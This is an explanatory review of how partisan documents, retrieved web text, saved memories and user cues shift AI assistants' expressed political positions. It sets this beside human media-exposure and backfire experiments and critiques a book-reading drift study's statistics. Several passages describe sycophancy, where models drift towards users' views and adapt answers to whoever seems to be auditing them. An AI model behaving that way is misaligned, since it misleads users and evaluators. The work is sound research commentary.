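# How partisan material shifts the political positions of AI assistants in use

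## What political drift is and how partisan material reaches an assistant

Political drift is a directional change in the political positions an AI assistant expresses, caused by material it processes after its release. AI assistants are products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Partisan material can reach them when users give them manifestos to summarise, ask them to search the news, or mention their own opinions. Suppose a user uploads a think tank's case against rent control and later in the same conversation asks whether the city should cap rents. If the assistant argues against the cap but would have stayed neutral without the upload, the document has shifted its expressed position.

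An assistant is built around a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, distinguishes this model from the product people use. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message), classifiers that block certain requests, and filters that alter some answers before the user sees them. Developers disclose only part of this, so an outsider who notices a political pattern usually cannot tell which layer produced it.

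### Training, and why it stops at release

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Timoneda describes three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in very large amounts of text. A model with only this training tends to continue a text instead of answering it. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce a question about Germany. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, and as few as a thousand pairs can be enough. The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to each prompt, human raters rank them, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer adjusts the weights towards answers that score well. The last two stages together make up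 post-training.

Training an assistant involves political choices, whether or not anyone intends them. Someone has to decide whether the assistant should respond to a question about abortion by taking a side, presenting several, or declining to answer. OpenAI publishes its rules for such cases in a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its rules in a constitution. Raters apply rules like these along with their own judgment. They also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns a general habit of agreeing with users, which researchers call sycophancy.

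After training, the developer freezes the model's weights, so praising a good answer in a chat doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The article gives two reasons for the freeze: new training tends to overwrite what a model already knows, and bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on user feedback. Safety testing also depends on the freeze. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and a model that kept learning would gradually become different from the one the developer tested. Chats can still affect a future model's weights, though more slowly, since OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user leaves a setting switched on.

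With the weights fixed, a document or a user can affect an answer only through the context, which is all the text a model has before it when it answers, including instructions, documents and earlier conversation. Anthropic compares it to a "working memory", separate from the data used in training. Every message and reply stays there, so a partisan essay from the start of a conversation is still present when the user asks about something else an hour later. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4.6 generation gives a standard limit of 200,000 tokens, which is two or three novels according to Transformer, and a limit of a million tokens for some models.

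Reading a text in context is different from being trained on it, though the two are easy to confuse. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary for general readers of one of the main experiments on drift, opens by describing Grok 4 as "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. The model had only read those words in its context, and the article later says that the drift needed no change to the weights. The difference matters in practice because an effect that depends on text in the context ends when that text is gone.

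### The routes in

The simplest way for partisan material to reach an assistant is in a document that the user uploads or pastes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* by giving assistants long political books to read.

Retrieval is less visible. The product fetches documents from the web or a document store and places them in the context before the model answers, and the user may never open them. Current assistants can also search without being asked, as Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) point out in *Reading Too Much into Context*. The paper cites a 2024 case in which Google's AI Overviews turned a sarcastic forum post into advice to keep cheese on a pizza with glue. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models discount text labeled as retrieved. They gave models accounts of good and bad experiences relevant to everyday,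 non-political decisions, presented either as the user's documents or as a tool's response. In four of five models, the accounts still pushed decisions in the expected direction when they came from the tool.

Users are also a source of partisan material. Someone who mentions a rally they attended, or writes "death tax" for "estate tax", adds a political signal to the context without uploading anything. Timoneda's experiment isolates this route by using scripted users who are identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. They reveal that identity in small talk and then all ask the same question. Political sycophancy is an assistant's movement towards the views it attributes to its user.

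Memory carries such signals from one conversation to the next. A product stores text, notes or summaries from past conversations and places them in new ones. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT saved individual facts from April 2024, mostly when a user told it to remember something. Since April 2025 a background process has also used the chat history to write its own account of the user, without needing a request. OpenAI's help pages say that remembered information can also come from files in the user's library and from connected apps. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, divides memory into four parts that a researcher can vary separately: which records exist, which of them the system selects for a given turn, how it words them, and where it inserts them, which may be the system prompt or a message that the user does not see. An answer can therefore depend on a remark the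 user made months ago without anything on the screen showing it.

Assistants also read text from other AI systems. They now often work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and may pass their results to other agents to read. Geng and colleagues had pairs of assistants debate each other. Outside the laboratory, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compared political discussion threads before and after ChatGPT appeared, and found that replies written with AI help aligned with the content already in the thread, including when that content was AI-written.

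These routes can combine within a single answer. Hagar gives an example in which an agent uses a memory about its user to phrase a web search, and the results then influence which sources it prefers.

### Four ways to measure an expressed position

In most studies of drift, researchers ask an assistant the same questions before and after it reads something, but the studies differ in what counts as an answer.

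Under forced choice the assistant must pick a side, for instance "support" or "oppose". The results are easy to count, but the method can create positions the assistant would not otherwise take. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. When the models were not told to choose, even the most compliant failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and several almost never picked one. Small changes of wording also reversed GPT-3.5's answers on 23 of the 62 propositions. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Those models are long out of date, but a before-and-after comparison still needs the same wording both times.

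A rating scale, from one to five or from 0 to 100, can detect shifts within one side of an issue, such as a move from 80 to 60. But acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, can distort ratings, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected open text alongside its five-point ratings. The meaning of a reported average also depends on how shifts are scored. Geng and colleagues subtract the first rating from the second and reverse the sign if the model began above 50, so moves from 30 to 45 and from 70 to 55 both score +15. Their average therefore measures how far answers moved away from the side where they started, and does not by itself show whether they moved left or right.

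Free-text answers come closest to ordinary use, but they need scoring, usually by a model judge, a language model that rates the political slant of another model's answers. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), for example, the judge compares an answer on a left-associated topic with one on a matching right-associated topic, looks for devices such as dwelling on a policy's drawbacks while ignoring its benefits, and gives a bias score from 0 to 2 and the direction of the bias. Since a judge may also have a political lean, Timoneda used two judges from different developers and checked them against human coders. Timoneda also treats a refusal as a result, which seems correct because an assistant that stops answering after it has read something has changed its behaviour, even if it leaves no stance to score. A researcher can code the stance in other answers as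 +1 (for), 0 (neutral) or -1 (against) and average these values over a set of contested questions to get a stance score.

Finally, researchers can watch what an assistant does. Geng and colleagues wrote tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies something about veganism. Hagar held the search results fixed and recorded which publishers an agent cited among its first three sources. Geng and colleagues found that what assistants said and what they did often changed by different amounts, so measuring only one doesn't show how much the other changed.

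None of these measures shows what a model believes, if it believes anything, so "expressed position" is a safer term than "belief". *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) calls the attribution of beliefs to language models "a subject of debate", but leans towards the view that the idea has some use. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for that view. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 differently framed questions about the same case, and tested whether a single hidden number, read as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models. But every case had a factual answer, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or which player in a game is the werewolf, and it is unknown whether anything similar holds for a view on gun control. Geng and colleagues use the word "beliefs", but note in a footnote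 that a model's outward answers need not match anything internal, as psychologists have long known of people.

### What does not count as drift

Political drift is movement away from the lean an assistant has before it reads anything. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the testing literature, reports several studies in which major assistants came out left-libertarian on political questionnaires, meaning left on economics and permissive on personal freedom. This starting lean is itself somewhat uncertain. Timoneda cites work in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) attributes part of the measured lean to models adapting to whoever seems to be testing them.

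Answers also vary by chance, because a model normally picks each token with some randomness. The noise floor is how much answers differ when someone repeats a question with nothing changed. Because of this variation, Hagar repeats every run and treats each one as a single draw from a distribution.

A study can report a gross shift, the share of answers that change at all, or a net shift, what remains after changes in opposite directions cancel. The difference matters because some answers change by chance. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, and after it reads some material, 10 answers move right and 8 move left. The gross shift is 18 points, and the net shift is 2 points to the right. If each of the 18 changes had gone left or right on a coin toss, a gap of two or more would still appear about four times in five, so this result is no evidence of a political direction. If all 18 had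 moved right, the gross shift would be the same, but chance would be very unlikely to explain the direction. Geng and colleagues give gross shifts as their headline percentages and report net shifts separately.

Some of the shift in an assistant's positions comes from reading any text, whatever its politics. Researchers can measure this part with a control text that is politically irrelevant and of similar length. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on politically rich text moved models' test scores no differently from further training on neutral text. Zheng and colleagues found that neutral text can also shift answers when models only read it, without further training. In their questions about working arrangements, neutral passages raised the preference for remote work by almost 8 percentage points.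 If they had compared partisan text only with no text, they would have mistaken that increase for persuasion.

When a user asks what a manifesto argues, a good answer summarizes the manifesto's opinions faithfully, and this is not drift. Drift would show only if the user later asked a political question that wasn't about the manifesto and the assistant answered differently than it would have without reading it.

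Drift is hardest to distinguish from learning. An assistant whose training ended last year should change its answer about whether a rent cap reduced building if it reads a sound new study of the question. Zheng and colleagues grant that a changed answer "is not necessarily an error", so they hold fixed all the information that ought to decide the answer, which means any remaining change has no good reason. In political writing, that information is rarely so easy to separate from the rest. A partisan essay on rent control is likely to contain real findings, chosen because they help one side, and an assistant that shifts after reading it may be responding to the findings, to the selection, or to the tone.

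## How partisan reading moves people: exposure experiments and the search for a backfire effect

Psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how partisan material changes people's opinions, and their experiments offer a point of comparison for AI assistants. One expectation among researchers has been that people move towards the side the material argues for. The other has been that people who encounter arguments against their own side think of objections and become more committed to it. Researchers call this movement away from the material's side backfire.

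The best evidence on everyday reading comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose some people, change what they read or watch in daily life, and compare them with people whose media diet stayed the same. These studies usually report effects in standard deviations, which measure how spread out answers are. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Many studies also use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party or politician from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers use the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties to measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other side. Affective polarization can change while a person's policy opinions stay the same.

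### Putting people in front of the other side

The best-known field evidence for backfire comes from Twitter. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later, the researchers offered a random selection of these users $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and advocacy groups on the opposing side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages. Before and after the month, they rated their agreement with ten policy statements, which placed each person on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

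Republicans who got the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points, or 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Bail and colleagues also report that the effect grew with attention, reaching 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly. Much of that increase comes from the calculation rather than from greater exposure. The calculation essentially divides the average effect of the offer by the share of people who complied, so a stricter definition of compliance shrinks that share and produces a larger estimate from the same data. The evidence for backfire is therefore the 0.12-point shift, from an experiment with 542 Republicans.

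Two months before the 2020 US election, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested much heavier exposure and found nearly the opposite result. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that they recruited 763 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News, who watched about 14 hours of it a week, and paid a random group of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. That group had 304 members, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, and averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week for almost four weeks. The researchers used quizzes to check that people were watching, and told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that participants got an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions right.

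Three days after the payments stopped, the viewers had moved towards CNN's account of events. They were less likely than the unpaid group to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and more likely to support voting by mail. They also rated Donald Trump about 3 points lower on the thermometer, but their trust in Joe Biden did not rise. Their attitudes to race, policing and climate change hardly changed, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how the viewers voted.

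The two researchers explain the shift by what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports the facts that help its side and leaves out the others. Fox said little about Trump's failures in handling the pandemic, and CNN said little about the agreements Trump brokered between Israel and two Arab states. People who changed channel therefore learned things they had not heard before. This explanation fits the results well, since the changes were concentrated on topics that CNN covered heavily. It also suggests that viewers do not correct for the filtering until they see the other channel. After the month of CNN, they were 0.20 standard deviations more inclined to doubt that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad.

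The finding may not hold for people who would refuse to watch CNN for money, since everyone in the experiment, paid or unpaid, had said they were willing to. Broockman and Kalla also had the budget to test only the effect of CNN on Fox viewers, so we can't tell from this study how a month of Fox would affect CNN viewers.

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) tested both directions with a much less intrusive intervention. In early 2018, Levy invited 37,494 American Facebook users to subscribe to up to four liberal or four conservative news outlets, with a third group getting no offer. Nobody was paid to subscribe, and about half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw. About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey.

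People offered outlets from the opposing side were slightly less hostile to the other party than people offered outlets from their own side. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations across everyone invited and 0.06 for those who subscribed because of the invitation, or less than one degree on the thermometer. Their opinions on political issues and figures did not change measurably, and the estimate was precise enough to make a sizeable change unlikely. In *The Facebook filter bubble* (American Economic Association, 2021), Levy guesses that this happened because participants better understood why the other party held its positions, without coming to share them. These results come from a second survey about 14 times as large as the Twitter experiment and show no backfire, although an occasional post in a feed is a weaker provocation than 24 retweets a day.

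### Changing the feed

Related experiments changed which posts people saw without changing their subscriptions. Academics ran the largest with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups who shared their politics. For three months, such content made up 36 percent of their feeds, compared with 54 percent in the control group. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, including hostility to the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

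This result is easy to overinterpret. The experiment reduced like-minded content, but most of what replaced it came from sources with no clear leaning, and content from the opposing side rose only from 21 to 28 percent. Only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw was political. The researchers also tested only a reduction, because they thought it unethical to show people more one-sided material. Nyhan and colleagues point out that adding such material might increase polarization more than removing it decreases it.

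Other experiments in the same collaboration removed political advertisements, limited reshared posts or put the feed in chronological order. These also found no effect on political attitudes, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

A recent experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives a reason to doubt that this settles the matter. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political opinions, as on Facebook. But switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved an overall index of their opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For example, 25 percent of them called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable,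 compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch changed party identification or hostility to the other party.

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people changing their own feeds. The algorithm showed them posts from conservative activists, some of them began to follow those activists, and the posts would have kept coming after the algorithm was turned off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off would miss this effect because it has already happened. This explanation is plausible but has some gaps. The difference in content was small. For Republicans and independents, conservative posts made up 54 percent of political posts in the algorithmic feed and 52 percent in the chronological one. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. One of the researchers told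 PsyPost (2026) that the effects were small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after only seven weeks, while most users have spent years with such feeds.

Two other experiments on X changed how many hostile posts people saw. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, they moved these posts down, or added more of them, in the feeds of 1,256 users. Users who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The posts also made people angrier and sadder as they scrolled, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions when they asked after the experiment.

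Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Over six months, they compared the platforms' usual ranking with five alternatives, such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the thermometer gap between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no effect on knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. The researchers tested ten outcomes, so one modest result could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. In both experiments, people's feelings about their opponents changed, which is different from a change in their positions on taxes or immigration.

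### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

The idea that opposing evidence hardens people's views predates social media. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies to read, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it did not. Each group thought the study supporting its view was better, and reported that its views had grown stronger. But the students were estimating how much their own views had changed, which people may not do accurately.

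The modern version comes from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war in terms that suggested Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. For some randomly chosen students, the article also reported the official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons before the invasion. About a third of conservatives who did not see this correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who did. In a second round, conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue also became more likely to believe the claim. A correction to a claim about Bush's policy on stem cell research neither backfired among liberals nor persuaded them.

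There were good reasons to take this finding seriously. The researchers had assigned the articles at random, the effect was large and appeared on two issues, and psychologists already had an explanation for it, called motivated reasoning. According to this explanation, people defend a threatened belief by searching their memory for arguments that support it, and they end up with more of these arguments than they started with.

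The evidence for the backfire was thinner than the headline result suggested. Each round had fewer than 200 students, and the backfire appeared only among the conservatives. Chance can produce large differences in samples this small, and only large differences reach statistical significance, so published effects tend to be exaggerated. The wording of the Iraq question was also a problem. Students had to say whether Iraq had possessed the weapons but Saddam Hussein had managed to hide or destroy them just before American forces arrived. A conservative who accepted that inspectors had found nothing could still agree, because this would explain why they had found nothing. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in the second round with a simpler question, the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had not had the weapons. They reported this in the same paper, but it attracted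 much less attention than the backfire.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), with five experiments covering 52 issues and more than 10,100 participants. They included polarized issues, where backfire should be most likely, but found no correction that caused it. Bail and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that two studies failed to replicate the earlier findings on corrections. They said their own experiment instead tested the effect of a month of opposing messages, which did not correct a particular error.

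Corrections are only one kind of unwelcome reading, and people might respond differently to arguments. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested this in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), with three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They defined backlash as readers of an opposing argument ending up further from it than similar people who did not read it. Measuring this requires a control group, because some readers' views might have hardened anyway. By this standard, they found no backlash on any of the three topics.

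Measurement error helps to explain why earlier researchers kept seeing backfire. Suppose someone rates a claim at either 4 or 6 out of 10 with equal chance, depending on their mood. If a researcher asks twice without intervening, the rating will rise by two points a quarter of the time. If the researcher gives a correction between the two questions, some of those rises will look like backfire. Tests of assistants have a similar noise floor. In *The backfire effect after correcting misinformation is strongly associated with reliability* (2022), Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested whether unreliable ratings could account for apparent backfire in people. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, people rated 21 false claims twice, with or without a correction in between. No claim backfired more with a correction than without one. Claims seemed to backfire more often when people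 rated them less consistently, with correlations of -0.61 and -0.73 between reliability and the rate of apparent backfire. The perceived importance of a claim made no difference.

Nyhan eventually came to a similar view. In *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he argues that other researchers and the press had exaggerated how general the original finding was. Corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. In his account, false beliefs survive because the improvement fades, or because politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim.

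Someone can find the opposing side's study less convincing than their own side's, as the students did in 1979, and still move a little towards the opposing side. So these results don't show that people read impartially. The further claim that such readers move further from the opposing side has mostly failed to replicate.

### Do both parties move together?

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues more generally that persuasive information moves people a small distance in its direction, and that people of different parties move by similar amounts. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans support a cap on rents, and both groups read a good case against it. On Coppock's account, support might fall to 65 and 25 percent. Both groups have moved towards the argument, but the gap between them is still 40 points. Political opponents may so often seem impossible to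 persuade because people notice that the disagreement remains and miss the movement on both sides.

In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), one of the studies behind this view, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby gave people one of five published opinion pieces. Readers moved towards the piece's position by about half a point on a seven-point scale, with similar shifts among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Their views on other issues barely changed.

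The result from Bail and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with parallel updating, which predicts that Republicans who follow a liberal account will become slightly more liberal. The Republicans in the study became more conservative. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so the result needs explaining.

The retweets may not have contained much persuasive information. They came from politicians and activists whom the participants already knew as opponents, and a stream of short messages from the other side may remind people which side they are on without giving them a reason to change their minds. Bail and colleagues could not identify the cause. They mention several other possibilities, including that Republicans reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the messages coming from members of an elite. If participants were reacting to who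 was speaking, the result limits Coppock's claim, which is about information and arguments, but does not refute the rest of it.

Part of the contrast with the Fox News experiment also comes from comparing different outcomes. Bail and colleagues measured general policy positions and found a small move away from the other side. Broockman and Kalla found little movement on comparable questions, such as those on race and climate change. The changes they found were mostly in beliefs about current events and opinions of politicians. Neither study found that Republicans came to support liberal policies.

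The feed experiments are mixed but lean towards Coppock. Piccardi and colleagues found no detectable difference between the parties. Nyhan and colleagues tested 272 subgroup effects and found none that was statistically significant, but they found no overall effect either. Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that Republicans and independents moved to the right while Democrats barely moved, as one would expect if people are more open to arguments they already half agree with. They caution that their sample was too small to test such differences reliably. On balance, similar movement across parties seems the best default assumption for factual information and reasoned argument, but a poor one for messages that mainly convey who is speaking.

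### What this predicts for another kind of reader

If an AI assistant responds to partisan material as people do, it should move towards the side the material argues for, whatever its initial lean. A left-of-centre assistant should move right after reading a conservative essay, and backfire should be rare.

How far an assistant's answers should move depends on which human studies are the right comparison. The op-ed experiment found a shift of half a point on a seven-point scale, or about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects in the Facebook experiments were far smaller or absent. Much of this gap probably arises because people in the op-ed experiment read one complete argument and answered questions about that issue, while people on Facebook scrolled past most posts and got the rest of their information elsewhere. An assistant that has just processed a whole document is much closer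 to the first situation, so it would be misleading to conclude from the null results on Facebook that machines are far easier to persuade than people. The op-ed experiment also suggests that the shift will be limited to the topic of the document. If an assistant's answers on abortion change after it reads an essay about taxes, it is responding differently from the people who read the op-eds.

The human studies also suggest that factual answers will move more than attitudes. The Fox viewers changed their minds about events in the election campaign but kept most of their political commitments. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood, found the same split during the 2016 election. Trump's supporters accepted corrections of some of his claims but did not like him any less as a result. A test that asks an assistant only for its opinions could therefore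 miss a change in the facts it gives, and a test of facts alone could miss a change in its opinions.

Persuasion in people usually fades, though at very different speeds. The effects of the op-eds lasted at least a month. Two months after the CNN experiment, the viewers had returned to Fox and the changes in their opinions had disappeared. On X, people who had followed new accounts kept receiving the same kind of material. In each case, what people see afterwards seems to matter at least as much as how well they remember the original material.

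The comparison with assistants is weaker here because people choose much of what they read. The Facebook users who saw less like-minded content were more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained, and the Fox viewers went back to Fox as soon as they were no longer paid to watch something else. Choices like these move people back towards their old opinions or, in the case of X, further towards new ones. An assistant has no such habits when a user gives it a document. The nearest equivalent is an assistant that writes its own search queries, since an earlier document could influence what it looks for next.

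Party identity has no clear counterpart in AI models either. People's friendships, families and sense of themselves are tied up with their politics, which gives them a reason to resist an argument even when they cannot answer it. A model's training may leave it with a political lean, but it has no fellow party members whose approval it could lose. Without such ties, its positions might be easier to shift than a committed partisan's. Their absence could also remove the most plausible cause of the backfire that Bail and colleagues found, unless the model has learned to imitate that reaction from its training text.

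Assistants also forget differently from people. A person who reads an essay soon forgets the details and keeps, at most, a general impression. An assistant has the exact text until the conversation ends, though the text may come to influence its answers less. Afterwards, it has only what the product saved to memory. We can therefore infer little about how long a shift in an assistant will last from the gradual decline that researchers measure in people over weeks.

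## What long partisan texts and lists of arguments do to an assistant's answers

If assistants respond like the people who read op-eds, a partisan text should move their answers towards its side, mostly on the subject it discusses. Geng and colleagues tested this by asking assistants the same political questions before and after they read or researched whole books.

### Reading whole books

The questions covered 51 policies, from gun control and abortion to a ban on TikTok and a cap on chief executives' pay. For each one, the assistant had to choose between a statement supporting the policy and one opposing it. The researchers picked seven works they classed as conservative and seven they classed as progressive. The conservative works include Machiavelli's *The Prince*, Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a policy programme for an American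 administration. The progressive works include the first volume of Marx's *Capital*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and a 2010 speech by Senator Bernie Sanders. The researchers cut each text off at 80,000 words and told the assistant to read it and summarize the parts that captured its spirit, without asking it to agree with anything.

In a second condition, the assistant got only the work's title and had to learn about the work using a research agent, a program that plans web searches and writes a report on what it finds.

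In one task that tested tool choices, the assistant staffs a border checkpoint and must approve or deny entry to a French business traveller who has no documents. A second model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the political position that the choice implied. In the published example, it classified a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official with no opinion on immigration might also turn away someone without papers.

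The table gives the gross shifts in answers and tool choices for each of the six models, in percent.

| Model | Answers changed after reading | Answers changed after research | Tool choices changed after reading | Tool choices changed after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
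| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Every model changed more of its answers after reading a work than after researching it, and the gap was widest for Grok 4 and GPT-5. Geng and colleagues say this is because research agents tend to take short excerpts and write short summaries, partly for copyright reasons, so the assistant never has the full text in its context. Tool choices, however, changed about as often after research as after reading.

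Some books had much larger effects than others. Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* changed 47 percent of Grok 4's answers and 41 percent of Claude's, while *A Theory of Justice* changed only one of GPT-5's 51 answers. The book-by-book results do not always match the averages in the table. They average 10.4 percent for GPT-5, compared with 13.5 in the table, and 32.5 percent for Grok 4's tool choices, compared with 23.3. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable.

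To test the effect of length, the researchers gave four of the models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive works. More text from the conservative works generally changed more answers, while the progressive works shifted answers either early or not at all. The researchers chose these four works because they had already produced visible changes, so a typical book might show a weaker pattern.

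The paper's figure of a 54.7 percent shift in GPT-5 comes from a separate experiment that did not involve partisan reading. Pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests, which the researchers had selected because the two models disagreed on them at the start. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 percent of its answers in these debates. GPT-5 therefore shifted more than Claude in debates but less after reading a book, so a single ranking of models by how persuadable they are would be misleading. AIhub's article on the work suggests that more capable models often shift more. The reading results only weakly support this, since GPT-5 changed fewer answers than Claude Sonnet 4 and about half as many as Grok 4.

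### How much of the shift could be noise

Geng and colleagues report no control text for the reading experiment, and no test in which they asked the questions twice with nothing in between. Their statistical test compares the share of changed answers with zero. That share can't be negative, so an assistant that answered every question at random would easily produce a low p-value. The test therefore can't distinguish a systematic shift from noise, although AIhub's article cites the low p-values as a sign that the shifts are systematic.

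Even a fairly consistent assistant can produce a large gross shift by chance. If it supports a policy with probability *p* each time someone asks, two separate answers will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 18 percent when *p* is 0.9, about the gross shift for Claude Sonnet 4 after reading, but only 2 percent when *p* is 0.99.

Other studies show that some models repeat their answers much more consistently than others. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model recommended a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents twice. Its recommendation changed in 15 percent of cases, though each party's total stayed almost the same. A choice among several parties leaves more room for change than a choice between support and opposition. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models answer a survey 20 times in the role of the same 30 people. Their reliability ranged from 0.52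 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical answers every time. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found values of about 0.97 and above for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one of two questions. The models in these studies were answering for or advising particular people, not giving their own positions, so the figures can't simply be subtracted from the shifts that Geng and colleagues found.

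The research condition is a better guide to the noise, since it used the same models and questions. Changes after research combine noise with any effect of the research itself, so the noise is unlikely to be much larger than those changes. By this estimate, noise could account for at most about 2 points of GPT-5's 13.5-point shift, up to 11 of Claude's 18 points and up to 11 of Grok 4's 27. It could account for most of the change in Gemini, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. The estimate could be too low, because a very long text might make answers less steady whatever its politics. Measuring that effect would require a neutral book of the same length.

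Noise could also explain most of the changes in tool choices. Gemini changed between 23 and 33 percent of its tool choices after each of the 14 works, whatever the author's politics. Grok 4 is an exception, because it changed between 59 and 70 percent of its choices after four of the conservative works, far more than after any research task.

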